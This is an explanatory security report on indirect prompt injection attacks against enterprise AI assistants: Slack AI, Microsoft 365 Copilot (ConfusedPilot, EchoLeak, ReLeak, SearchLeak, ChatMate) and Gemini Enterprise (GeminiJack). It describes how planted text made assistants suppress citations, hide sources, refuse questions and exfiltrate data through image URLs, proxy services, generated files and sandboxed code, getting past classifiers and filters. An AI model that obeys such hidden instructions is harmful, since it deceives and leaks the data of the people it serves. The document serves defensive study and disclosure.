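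Slack's reply is correct about public channels, and the design is easy to defend because it helps a new employee find an answer in a channel they have never heard of. But the reply addresses whether the victim was allowed to read the planted message, which nobody disputed. The damage came from the message's effect on an answer that also contained a private key. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (2024), took the reply as a sign that Slack didn't yet understand the problem.

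Slack may have had some excuse, because it was judging a particular video and says the reference in that video led to a public channel. A reviewer who relied on that reference could have concluded that the supposedly stolen information had been public all along.

PromptArmor published its report on 20 August, six days after first contacting Slack. It said the new file feature had made the risk serious enough that customers needed a chance to change their settings. Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an existing account in the same workspace could phish other users for certain data. At that time, it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. In a second statement, quoted in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, Slack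 said the patch ensured attackers "cannot exploit this issue" and promised to notify customers if it learned of any unauthorised access.

The demonstrated attack required an account, a good guess about a colleague's question, and a click. These requirements rule out a stranger attacking thousands of companies at once, but they are much easier to meet inside a large company. Any employee's account would do, including one that an outsider had taken over, and it gave the attacker a way to reach secrets in channels that the account itself couldn't open.

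The word "phish" also makes the attack sound more familiar than it was. In ordinary phishing, the victim receives a suspicious message and then types a password into a fake page. Here the company's own assistant presented the link in answer to the victim's question, and the key was already in the address, so one click was enough. Training employees to distrust links from strangers wouldn't help much against this attack.

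The software around the model determines whether a leak requires a click, and other software may not require one. PromptArmor's later report, *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, covers AI agents that people talk to through services such as Slack and Telegram. These services can generate link previews by automatically contacting the linked address. If an agent posts a malicious link containing private data, the preview can send the data out before anyone clicks. This applies to agents that post messages, and it isn't evidence that Slack AI's answers leaked data without a click in 2024.

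Slack's statement that it had no evidence of unauthorised access is probably accurate, but it is weak evidence that nobody had used the flaw. In a successful attack, Slack's records would show an authorised developer searching messages they were allowed to read. The key would leave through the developer's browser, in a request to a server that Slack doesn't run. Slack also said that it did not store search answers on disk. Slack could have searched public channels for planted messages, and perhaps it did, but the statement came only a day after publication and doesn't describe the investigation.

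It doesn't describe the patch either. Slack could have stopped the attack by removing certain links from answers, changing the model's instructions or changing which messages it retrieved. Removing links would block this way of leaking data, but a planted message could still alter an answer.

### What Slack has documented since

Slack now lists the protections for its AI features in its *Guide to the Slack AI Guardrails*. They include "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection, filtering of web addresses to prevent phishing, and checks on the format of the output. Administrators can also set content filters to one of three levels. The default level is meant to block prompt attacks, among other things, and the other guardrails stay on even if an administrator turns these filters off.

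Address filtering is the most direct defense against the 2024 attack, because it can work even when the model has followed the instructions in the planted message. The content filters are harder to assess. Slack says they apply to features that rely on user input, such as search. If they examine only what the user types, they would have missed the 2024 attack, in which the user typed an ordinary request for an API key. The guide doesn't explain how the context engineering works or report how often any of the protections stops an attack.

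Slack's privacy assurances still concern what members can read. Slack's current security page promises that AI features use only data the member can access, and that AI search never returns anything regular search wouldn't. Both promises held throughout PromptArmor's demonstration. The same page says that answers "may include" citations, so a user still can't count on seeing every message that shaped an answer.

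Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, can now connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI agents to tools and data. Slack's examples are checking a Jira ticket and querying customer records in Salesforce. An administrator must approve each connection, and the outside service applies the permissions of the user who is asking. The first release can only read from these services, and Slack says that later tools for changing or deleting things will ask the user to confirm each action. But reading a ticket still brings its author's text into the assistant's context, and that author may never have had a Slack account.

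## Shared documents: ConfusedPilot and GeminiJack

PromptArmor's attacker had to post in a Slack channel, which required an account in the victim's workspace. An attacker can use a shared file instead, and may not need an account to share it. In ConfusedPilot, a set of attacks that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin published in 2024, an employee shares a false report and Microsoft 365 Copilot repeats it to an executive. In GeminiJack, which Noma Security published in December 2025, someone outside a company shares a document and Google's Gemini Enterprise sends that person the company's data.

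### A false report on its own

RoyChowdhury and colleagues explain their attacks with an invented company that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a quarterly report showing that revenue rose by 25 to 65 per cent in three districts and that the company will expand into a fourth. Bob, the executive sales director, decides on expansion and asks Copilot for the figures. Eve, a saleswoman in Alice's division, has no say in the decision but wants the company to pull out of the region.

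Eve writes her own report with almost the same title as Alice's. In her version, revenue is much lower, every district is shrinking and the company is about to close its operations there. She saves the report on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, and shares it with Alice and Bob, which her account allows her to do.

The attack fails. When Bob asks about jacket sales, Copilot gives Eve's version, adds that a document by Alice shows the opposite, and links to both. Bob would probably ask Eve where her numbers came from.

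Single false texts worked better in the laboratory, where one text planted using the method of Zou and colleagues produced the attacker's chosen answer more than half the time. One likely reason is that those tests used factual questions with one short answer, which left the model little room to mention a disagreement, whereas Copilot wrote several paragraphs and named its sources.

### What the added instructions changed

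Eve then adds a sentence to her report to say that it takes precedence over other documents on the subject and to tell the assistant to leave them out. Copilot now answers from her report alone. Alice's report is still on the drive and Bob still has permission to read it, but he can't tell from the answer that it exists. The researchers found that the sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the report. In one version, they described all other information as out of date, an idea that Zhang and colleagues later used in CorruptRAG.

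The answer still links to Eve's report, so Bob could notice that a saleswoman, not the regional manager, wrote it. Eve therefore adds a request to the report that it not be cited, supposedly for privacy reasons. Copilot then gives the false figures without a source. RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that users may take such an answer for Copilot's own general knowledge and trust it more than it deserves. Bob could reject every answer without a citation, but Eve would then have made Copilot less useful to him.

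Eve can also stop Copilot from answering Bob's question by labeling her report confidential. Copilot then refuses, even though Alice's report answers the question and has no such label. The researchers attribute this to Copilot's content controls and suggest that the model treated everything in the context as confidential. This attack is less harmful than a false answer, because Bob knows after a refusal that he needs to look for the report himself.

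The citations failed because text in a document could influence whether Copilot displayed them. A program outside the model could list every file that the search had put into the context. Nothing written in Eve's report could remove it from that list, and Alice's report would be listed too. Bob would still have to read the list and notice the conflict.

Copilot sometimes needs to follow instructions in retrieved documents to do what the user asks. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of last season's sales that follows a tutorial on summarising sales reports. The tutorial consists of instructions, so a ban on following instructions in retrieved documents would block it along with Eve's sentence.

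### The tests on Copilot

The researchers tested the commercial Copilot product. They built a SharePoint drive from the texts in HotpotQA, one of the benchmarks that Zou and colleagues used, with up to 500 folders of 1,000 files each. They then added 100 to 500 genuine documents on the target subject, plus malicious documents equal to 1 or 10 per cent of that number. They asked Copilot the same question repeatedly and recorded how long the answer took to change.

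| Change in Copilot's answer | 1 malicious and 100 genuine documents | 50 malicious and 500 genuine documents |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the false report | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Leaves out the citation | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
| Refuses to answer | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |
| Leaves out the citation, once the false report has displaced the others | 38 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Refuses to answer, once the false report has displaced the others | 57 seconds | 138 seconds |

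All the changes took effect within 12 minutes. The researchers attribute the delay mainly to the time Copilot needs to index and retrieve more documents, so it is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. Eve can allow for the delay by sharing her report the evening before Bob prepares for a meeting.

In another test, the attacker could open only half of the 500 genuine documents. With five malicious documents, Copilot took 587 seconds to switch to the false report, compared with 336 seconds when the attacker could open all 500. It is unclear why the attacker's access should affect the delay. The attack still worked, which supports the researchers' claim that the attacker needs no permissions on the documents being displaced.

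RoyChowdhury and colleagues report how long each attack took but not how often it succeeded, which is an important weakness compared with the laboratory results. They give a time for every combination, which suggests that each one worked eventually, but a company couldn't use these times to estimate the chance that one false report would mislead Copilot on a given day.

In several of the conversations printed in the paper, Copilot combines Alice's revenue figures with Eve's falling percentages, and in one it names Alice as the author of Eve's report. Copilot may have mixed up the two reports, or the researchers may have made mistakes when they wrote out the examples, so the conversations are safer to read as illustrations than as transcripts.

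RoyChowdhury and colleagues also had some commercial interest in the subject, since they worked under Mohit Tiwari, a professor and the chief executive of the data-security company Symmetry Systems. This is no reason to doubt the basic finding, which anyone with access to Copilot in 2024 could have checked. However, the tests only show how Copilot behaved at that time.

### The phantom document

Eve may delete her report to remove the evidence. Copilot's index updates only at intervals, so Copilot can still use the report for a while after she deletes it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a phantom document. Copilot gives Bob the false figures with a link that looks legitimate but leads to an error page, so he can't open the report to check it or find out from the link who wrote it. An administrator might still be able to recover the file or find it in the logs.

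The researchers measured how long a phantom document lasted:

| What the user deleted | False information | Genuine information |
|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Only the relevant text in it | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

These times are so short that Eve would have to delete the report within a minute or so of Bob's question, which is possible if she sits near him but hard to arrange otherwise. A system that checks its sources only once a day, however, could keep a phantom document for hours. The same delay in updating can leak a confidential file that someone shared by mistake and then withdrew.

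The false figures can outlast the phantom document if someone copies them. Bob might paste Copilot's answer into a memo and share it, which puts the figures back into the index under his name. Copilot can then retrieve the memo for other employees, long after Eve has deleted her report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack. They say they combined an instruction to ignore other documents with the phantom effect, but they didn't measure how far false information spreads through a company.

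Copying can also make provenance labels misleading. A label that records the author would correctly identify Bob as the memo's author, and a system that trusts senior staff more than junior staff would then trust the false figures more than it had in Eve's report. To prevent this, the label on Copilot's answer would have to list the answer's source documents and stay attached when Bob pastes the text elsewhere.

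### A file from outside the company

Unlike Eve, GeminiJack's attacker didn't need an account at the company. The attack targeted Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for companies, which can answer questions using data from Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs and other sources. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the attacker needed only a specially crafted document, calendar invitation or email, all of which outsiders can ordinarily send to employees. Noma explained that an attacker could share a Google Doc without sending a notification, so the employee might not know it was there.

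Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, reproduces Noma's description of the attack. The attacker prepares an item on a topic employees often ask about, such as budgets, and hides instructions in it. When an employee later asks Gemini Enterprise for the company's budget plans, the search retrieves the attacker's item, and the software puts it into the context.

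Gemini then follows the hidden instructions as well as the employee's request. It searches the company's data for terms the attacker chose and adds what it finds to the address of an image on the attacker's server. The employee's browser requests that address automatically.

Unlike PromptArmor's Slack demonstration, the attack is zero-click, although the employee does have to ask a question that retrieves the attacker's item.

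The employee can also receive the budget information they asked for, so the answer gives them little reason to be suspicious. Security software also has few signs of an attack to detect. Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, writes that email scanners found clean content, endpoint software found no malware and data-loss tools registered a standard AI query. The theft looked like a request for an image.

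Like PromptArmor, both teams got their instructions retrieved by attaching them to a subject the victim would ask about. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company can guess that it has a budget.

### How connected sources extended the attack

PromptArmor's attacker could steal only what the developer's question had brought into the context. In GeminiJack, the planted text could start new searches, so it didn't have to be about the data the attacker wanted.

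Write q for the employee's question and p for the planted passage, and let q′ be the search that the attacker wants. The attack then has two stages:

q → C, where C contains p

p → q′ → C′, where C′ ⊆ R(v)

C is the text retrieved for the employee's question, C′ is the text retrieved for the attacker's search, and R(v) is again everything that the employee v may read. An employee's question about budgets could therefore let the attacker steal emails about a lawsuit. Both searches return only text that the employee may read, and the attacker needs no permissions of their own.

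Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* quotes Noma on why the flaw's reach was so wide. A company chooses in advance which data sources the system may use, and the system then has "persistent access to these data sources for all user queries." An administrator who connects Gmail so that employees can find old messages also lets the system search Gmail when someone asks about a spreadsheet.

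An attacker can plant text in any connected source and steal data from any connected source. Gmail alone allows one combination, in which an email leads to the theft of other emails. Gmail, Calendar and Docs together allow nine, because an item in any of the three can direct a search of any of the three. A company that restricts outside sharing of documents may still expose them through a calendar invitation.

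The attacker needed no inside knowledge to choose what to steal. Ticong notes that general terms such as "salary" and "acquisition" were enough to direct Gemini to sensitive material.

Paganini's article says that a single GeminiJack injection could steal years of emails, the full calendar and entire document repositories. One answer probably couldn't leak that much, because the model would have to retrieve all that text and write it into one web address, and both the context and the address have practical length limits. The attacker would more plausibly get selected extracts. However, the planted item stays in the index, so later searches could leak more, including searches by other employees who have access to it.

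Ticong's article also says that the flaw affected "millions of users", but gives no source for the number. SecurityWeek more cautiously describes what attackers could have done. Noma demonstrated a theft in its own test, which is not evidence that anyone stole a customer's data.

### Google's fix

Press accounts differ on whether Google learned of the flaw in May or June. Noma said that it reported the problem on the day it found it, and Paganini gives the date as "05/06/25", which could mean 5 June or 6 May. SecurityWeek puts the report in May and Infosecurity Magazine puts it in June. June is more likely, because SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* also gives June, and its reporter had corresponded with Noma's research lead. AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise*, an entry in an online catalogue hosted by MIT, gives June too.

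Noma ran its original test in June, before the product had its present name. Google announced Gemini Enterprise on 9 October 2025, in Kurian's *Introducing Gemini Enterprise*. Noma wrote that it had found the flaw in Gemini Enterprise "and previously in Vertex AI Search", Google's platform for building search and recommendation tools, so the June test was presumably on Vertex AI Search or an earlier version of the assistant.

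Google confirmed in August that it had received the report, and the companies had resolved the problem by November. Noma published its findings on 8 December. PromptArmor had given Slack only six days. Customers had to wait about six months to learn of the risk, but Google had fixed the flaw by then.

Google told SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the vulnerability. Google had no reason to exaggerate the flaw, so its existence is well established. The attack's likelihood of success is much less certain. Noma published a video of a successful attack, but the press accounts give no success rate, and the AI Agent Index found no third-party testing of Gemini Enterprise that could supply one.

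According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search interact with the systems that retrieve and index documents. It also separated the two products completely, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows or RAG capabilities as Gemini Enterprise.

The separation should stop a Vertex AI Search query from triggering the workflow that Noma attacked. It can't protect Gemini Enterprise by itself, because Gemini Enterprise still has to read a company's documents to answer questions about them. Protection there depends on how Google now handles retrieved text.

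Noma's report says that the fix "addresses the core issue of instruction/content confusion". But Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details. Levi didn't know whether Google had cleaned the retrieved content, changed how the software parses it or rebuilt part of the pipeline. Without those details, it is hard to see how Noma could know that the fix addresses the general problem and not just the demonstrated attack. Google doesn't claim to have solved prompt injection in general. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from.

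### False answers and stolen data

| | ConfusedPilot | GeminiJack |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus writer | An employee | An outsider who shares a document or sends an email or invitation |
| Aim | Make a colleague believe something false, or get no answer | Extract the company's data |
| What the victim sees | A false answer or a refusal | An answer that may be correct |
| Exit channel | None needed | An image address |
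| Published evidence | Timed tests on Copilot | A video, and Google's confirmation |

A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against the other. If Gemini Enterprise had refused to load images from unknown servers, the demonstrated theft would have failed, but the same rule in Copilot wouldn't have helped Bob, who needed to see Alice's report.

Keeping outsiders' files out of the index would have blocked GeminiJack's attacker but not Eve. A complete list of sources would have helped Bob more than GeminiJack's victim, who had received a useful answer and would have had little reason to check the list.

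ConfusedPilot covers insiders who cause false answers, and GeminiJack covers outsiders who steal data, because those are the cases the two teams chose to test. RoyChowdhury and colleagues considered only attackers inside the company, partly because they thought vendors paid too much attention to outside threats. An outside supplier could also share a false price list, and an employee could use GeminiJack's method to steal from a manager's mailbox.

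An insider like Eve can guess the victim's questions more easily, but her name is on the document, and she can lose her job. An outsider can send the same document to thousands of companies and needs to guess right at only a few.

### ChatMate and the uploaded document

ConfusedPilot and GeminiJack describe products as they were in 2024 and 2025. Researchers from Rubrik Zero Labs, part of the data-security company Rubrik, presented an attack called ChatMate at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026) identifies the target as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

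*Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026) describes ChatMate, an attack that starts when an employee uploads a Word document for some ordinary task, so it doesn't depend on an index. The document contains white text on a white background, which gets the assistant to run the attacker's code in its sandbox, an isolated environment where it normally runs programs to analyse files or build spreadsheets. The code gains additional privileges and uses a separate flaw in the cloud infrastructure to reach a server with internet access. The attacker can then send prompts to the employee's live session, which has the employee's access to company data, and read the answers.

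ChatMate gave the attacker more control than GeminiJack did, because the attacker could read one answer before deciding what to ask next instead of having to write all the instructions in advance. Joe Hladik, who leads Rubrik Zero Labs, told SiliconANGLE that the attack potentially exposed files in SharePoint and OneDrive. Rubrik sponsored that interview and sells tools for managing AI agents, but Microsoft evidently took the underlying flaw seriously. It paid a $48,000 bounty for the flaw and patched it in June 2026, according to Callahan at the news site Forkast.

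ChatMate is only indirect evidence about document indexes, because the employee uploaded the file rather than a search finding it. It does show that text in a document could still take control of a Copilot session in 2026. The flaw that Callahan describes was in Azure Kubernetes Service, which runs software in Microsoft's cloud. Fixing it closes the way out of the sandbox, but Copilot may still follow hidden text in Word documents.

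## Email as a way in: EchoLeak and ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

ChatMate's attacker had to get an employee to upload a Word document. An attacker using email needs only an address, because mail servers accept messages from strangers and Copilot indexes the mailbox. In January 2025, Aim Security's research department, Aim Labs, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data to the sender, even if the recipient never opened it. The researchers named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

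Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. In December 2026 the same team, by then called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks that start with an email and named them ReLeak.

### How one email got past three controls

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account and can't query Copilot, but can email an employee who uses it at least occasionally. The email contains only text, and an ordinary spam filter lets it through. When the employee later asks a question and the search retrieves the email, the model follows the instructions in it. The model picks out the most sensitive information in the context and writes it into the address of an image. The browser then requests the image automatically, as in GeminiJack.

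Microsoft had built three controls that should have prevented this. One was a classifier meant to block planted instructions before they reached the model. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the team got past it by phrasing the email as if the instructions were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI. Such emails are hard for any classifier to catch because business mail is full of instructions, such as a request to compile some figures and leave one client out. A classifier that blocked them all would also block much of the mail that employees want Copilot to read. Ravia adds that good training examples are scarce because injections vary so much in topic, tone and language.

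Copilot's link filter was meant to keep data inside the company even if the classifier missed an email. It removed links to outside websites from each answer before the employee saw them, which would probably have stopped the attack on Slack AI. But Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat window turns into formatted text, and Markdown has more than one way to write a link. The filter caught only the usual one, while the chat window also turned the others into working links. The filter had the same gap for images, which load automatically, so the researchers no longer needed the employee to click.

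The last control was a content security policy, a web page's list of the servers from which the browser may load images and other content. The attacker's server wasn't on Copilot's list, so the browser blocked the image. But the list had about 30 entries, mostly Microsoft's own domains, and the researchers searched these for a service that would fetch other addresses on request. They first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that had no such condition. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server acted as a second confused deputy by passing the request on to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The policy couldn't prevent this because it restricts only which servers the browser itself contacts.

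Copilot normally names its sources, so the employee might still have noticed a stranger's email among them. To prevent this, the researchers wrote in the email that its "recipient" should not mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons. RoyChowdhury and colleagues had used a privacy excuse for the same purpose in ConfusedPilot. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee saw only what looked like a broken image or link.

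The link filter and the Teams service failed because of ordinary software mistakes, which Microsoft could find and fix. The classifier's failure is harder to fix because the attacker can always rephrase the email.

As in the Slack case, the attack did not bypass read permissions. Aim, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, says these permissions give users access only to their own files. EchoLeak could take anything in the context, including the whole chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved to answer the user's question. Aim's account doesn't describe the email starting new searches, as GeminiJack's planted text did, so sensitive data had to be in the context already. Reddy and Gujral write more broadly that the email could make Copilot access internal files, but they worked from published material and did not reproduce the attack.

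It is unclear whether a company could have protected itself. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But the team's question-and-answer page, Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, says that companies can configure Copilot to disregard external emails. Both statements could be true at different times, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced such options. The drawback of the setting is that Copilot cannot help a salesperson find what a customer wrote last month.

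Microsoft deployed its fix in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report, and customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had found no evidence of exploitation. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "Exploitation: none" in the official record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces. This is better evidence than Slack had in 2024, because Slack couldn't see the request that carried the key away. EchoLeak's stolen data left through a Teams server that Microsoft runs, so Microsoft may have had logs to check.

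Fortune (2025) described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, while Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of attacks already known from a dozen products. These descriptions are compatible because the attack on Slack AI had the same structure but needed a click, and EchoLeak was new in exploiting a set of gaps that made the click unnecessary.

### What "scope violation" means

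Aim Labs proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened inside the model. Ravia defines it as a case where an attacker's instructions, arriving in untrusted input, make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company directed the model to information that was not in the email. Ravia's comparison with traditional security describes a confused deputy.

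Ravia defends the new term with an analogy to memory bugs. "Buffer overflow" covers many flaws in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The narrower term "stack overflow" helped programmers develop a specific protection, a marker value next to the vulnerable memory that reveals the overflow when it changes. Similarly, a defender could look for external text that directs the model to internal data, and not only for wording that resembles an injection. The argument has some merit, because an attacker can rephrase an email endlessly but can't steal the company's data without referring to it.

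The definition is hard to apply, though. Suppose a customer writes to ask for a delivery date, and an employee tells Copilot to draft a reply. The customer's email directs the model to an internal schedule, and the employee wants it to. The employee asked for a reply, but it is unclear whether that counts as explicit consent to use the schedule. Software also can't simply check whether the model "attended" to trusted data, since the model mixes its inputs.

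Ravia's example also uses "untrusted" to mean "from outside the organisation". A company that used this definition would have no protection against PromptArmor's attacker in Slack or the saleswoman in ConfusedPilot, who were both colleagues of their victims. Aim was selling guardrails against scope violations at the time, so it had a commercial reason to promote the term.

### Two severity scores for one flaw

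Articles about EchoLeak give its severity as either 9.3 or 7.5 out of 10. Both scores use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that calculates severity from a few judgements about a flaw. The record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists Microsoft as the assigner and gives 9.3. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows 9.3 at the top of the page and 7.5 further down. The lower score probably comes from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

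Both scores assume that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, without an account, without special difficulty and without any action by the victim. These four judgements give an exploitability of

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

Both scores also reflect a severe loss of confidentiality. If that is the only damage, the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6, and adding the exploitability score of 3.9 gives 7.5.

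Microsoft judged two things differently. It counted a small loss of integrity, meaning that the attacker could alter some information as well as read it. It also marked the flaw's "scope" as changed. In CVSS this means that a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority, and it has nothing to do with Aim's scope violation. A changed scope gives the impact more weight and multiplies the total by 1.08. The four possible combinations are:

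| | No loss of integrity | Small loss of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 |

Microsoft's judgements seem to fit the attack better. The email did alter Copilot's answer, if only by adding an image and hiding a source. Scope is more debatable because the flaw was in Copilot while the data came from mailboxes and files. But all of these belong to Microsoft 365, and Copilot was allowed to read the mailboxes and files.

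Neither score reflects how likely Copilot is to retrieve the email, so an attack that works on one question in a thousand could get the same 9.3 as one that works every time.

### RAG spraying

An attacker who knew what the employee would ask could write the email to match. Ravia considered this a poor strategy, because one short email gives the search engine only one vector to find, and only a narrow set of questions comes close to it. The team wanted its text to lie near as many questions as possible, which it called "RAG spraying". It considered sending many emails, but chose to send one very long email that the software would cut into many chunks.

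The attacker's text, in chunks c₁ to c_m, enters the context under the same condition as in the laboratory tests, applied to its best chunk:

max sim(E(q), E(cᵢ)) > s_K(q)

The attack needs only one chunk to be retrieved. If an employee's questions were spread evenly across 50 topics, and each chunk were retrieved for exactly one topic, one chunk would be retrieved for 2 per cent of the questions, and 20 chunks on different topics would cover 40 per cent.

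The team's original idea was to spread out the chunks by repeating the same instructions with random character changes. A language model can still read such text, but an embedding model may place it elsewhere in the embedding space. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered version fell as low as 0.7, lower than between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But to use this against Copilot, the team would have needed to know which embedding model it used, and Microsoft hadn't published that.

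Instead, the researchers divided the email into sections, each with a heading on a common workplace subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under every heading. This layout also made chunking help the attacker, because a chunk from almost anywhere in the email could contain both a plausible subject and a full set of instructions.

Copilot retrieved the email when the researchers asked about "various topics", but Ravia doesn't say how many questions they tried or how many failed.

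This is consistent with the laboratory finding of Chang and colleagues that a search engine never retrieved an unoptimised instruction, because their instruction had no topic, whereas every section of the EchoLeak email had one. The email's headings were in effect handwritten triggers, much like the copied questions that often worked in the same tests. The EchoLeak researchers adapted the text to likely questions without using a computer search to optimise it.

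The malicious email may also have competed with fewer relevant items in the EchoLeak test, since an ordinary mailbox may contain nothing useful about leave of absence. Copilot's search may have helped too, because it favours recent items, and any keyword matching would raise the rank of a heading that names the subject. Ravia didn't know whether Copilot used a vector database.

Another possible explanation is that the two teams measured different things. The laboratory study measured how often ordinary queries retrieved the planted text. Aim's researchers chose their own questions, presumably with the email's headings in mind, and only needed to show that the attack could work. To find out how often spraying succeeds, someone would have to plant such an email in real mailboxes and replay questions that employees had asked before the email existed. No one appears to have published such a test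 for Copilot.

### ReLeak's three exits

Simonovich (2026) announced Cato's three new attacks in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. They all begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that the employee doesn't have to open and an ordinary question that leads Copilot to retrieve it. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot didn't carry out blatant commands, but the researchers could deceive it with instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Microsoft's injection classifier stopped none of the attacks, which differ in how they extract the data.

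In the first attack, Copilot puts the data into the URL of an image in its answer. The browser loads the image through Bing, whose servers forward the request to the attacker. EchoLeak worked the same way but used Teams instead of Bing. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. The fix for EchoLeak evidently didn't remove every service that would fetch a URL supplied by an outsider.

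In the second attack, Copilot writes a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing a link with the data in its address, and saves it to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. Microsoft's background software then processes the file and follows the link. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. A content security policy can't prevent this, because it applies only to browsers. Checking the text of Copilot's answer wouldn't help either if the link appears only in the file.

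The third and most direct attack uses Copilot's ability to write and run Python code in a sandbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato's researchers got around this restriction, and the code sent the data straight to their server.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, matches each flaw to its patch date:

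| Exit | What contacts the attacker's server | CVE number | Patched in 2026 | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image address | Bing's servers | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | None |
| Generated file | Microsoft's background processing | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | None |
| Code interpreter | Code in Copilot's sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | 8.6 |

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took four to seven weeks to fix the code interpreter and 12 to 16 weeks to fix each of the other two.

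Microsoft rated the code interpreter flaw "Critical". That label starts at 9.0 on the CVSS scale, so the rating presumably comes from Microsoft's separate severity labels. Antipov reports that the CVSS score was originally 7.4. For a flaw that only leaks data and has a changed scope, the formula gives 7.4 if the victim has to do something and 8.6 if not. Microsoft may therefore have first counted the employee's question to Copilot as an action and later reversed that decision, although other combinations of judgements also produce 7.4.

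Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws affected these agents.

### SearchLeak: the same kind of exit without a planted email

Microsoft had already learned of another attack, SearchLeak, that used Bing in a similar way to send out stolen data. The attack, which the data-security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, combined three flaws in Copilot's enterprise search. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) lists emails, SharePoint and OneDrive files, and one-time login codes among the data an attacker could have stolen.

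In SearchLeak, the attacker put the instructions into a link to Copilot's own search page, and clicking the link submitted them as if the employee had typed them. The attacker therefore didn't need to add anything to the index or guess what the employee would ask. To get the data out, the attack exploited a timing flaw in how the page displayed Copilot's answer and then, as Antipov describes, a channel through Bing much like ReLeak's.

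However, SearchLeak required the employee to click a link. Employees learn to be wary of links, and companies scan them, but this one led to a real Microsoft domain, so ThaiCERT warned that phishing filters might have difficulty detecting it. An EchoLeak or ReLeak email has no link to make the employee wary. It can stay in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it to answer a question, possibly weeks later.

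A company that kept all outside mail out of Copilot's index would have stopped EchoLeak and the ReLeak attacks but not SearchLeak. If Microsoft had closed every route through Bing after SearchLeak, it would have stopped ReLeak's image attack but not ReLeak's other two attacks.

### Has there been too little progress?

Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI, so it benefits from a gloomy verdict, and there is some evidence against it. Microsoft patched all three flaws on its own servers before Cato published anything, and customers didn't need to act. Cato knew of no real attacks or affected customers. It also had to find new ways to get data out, which suggests that Microsoft had closed at least the route through Teams.

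The absence of known attacks is only moderately reassuring. In all three ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's infrastructure sent the last request, so Microsoft could in principle look for traces. But Cato, which reported that there were no known victims, can't see other companies' Copilot traffic. A careful attacker would also have used the flaws sparingly.

Cato's account of how the attacks begin is better supported. About a year and a half after EchoLeak's disclosure, a stranger's email could still make Copilot act against the employee it was working for, and the classifier missed the email in all three attacks. Microsoft's patches block ways of sending data out one at a time, but each new ability it gives Copilot may add another, as the document generator and code interpreter did.

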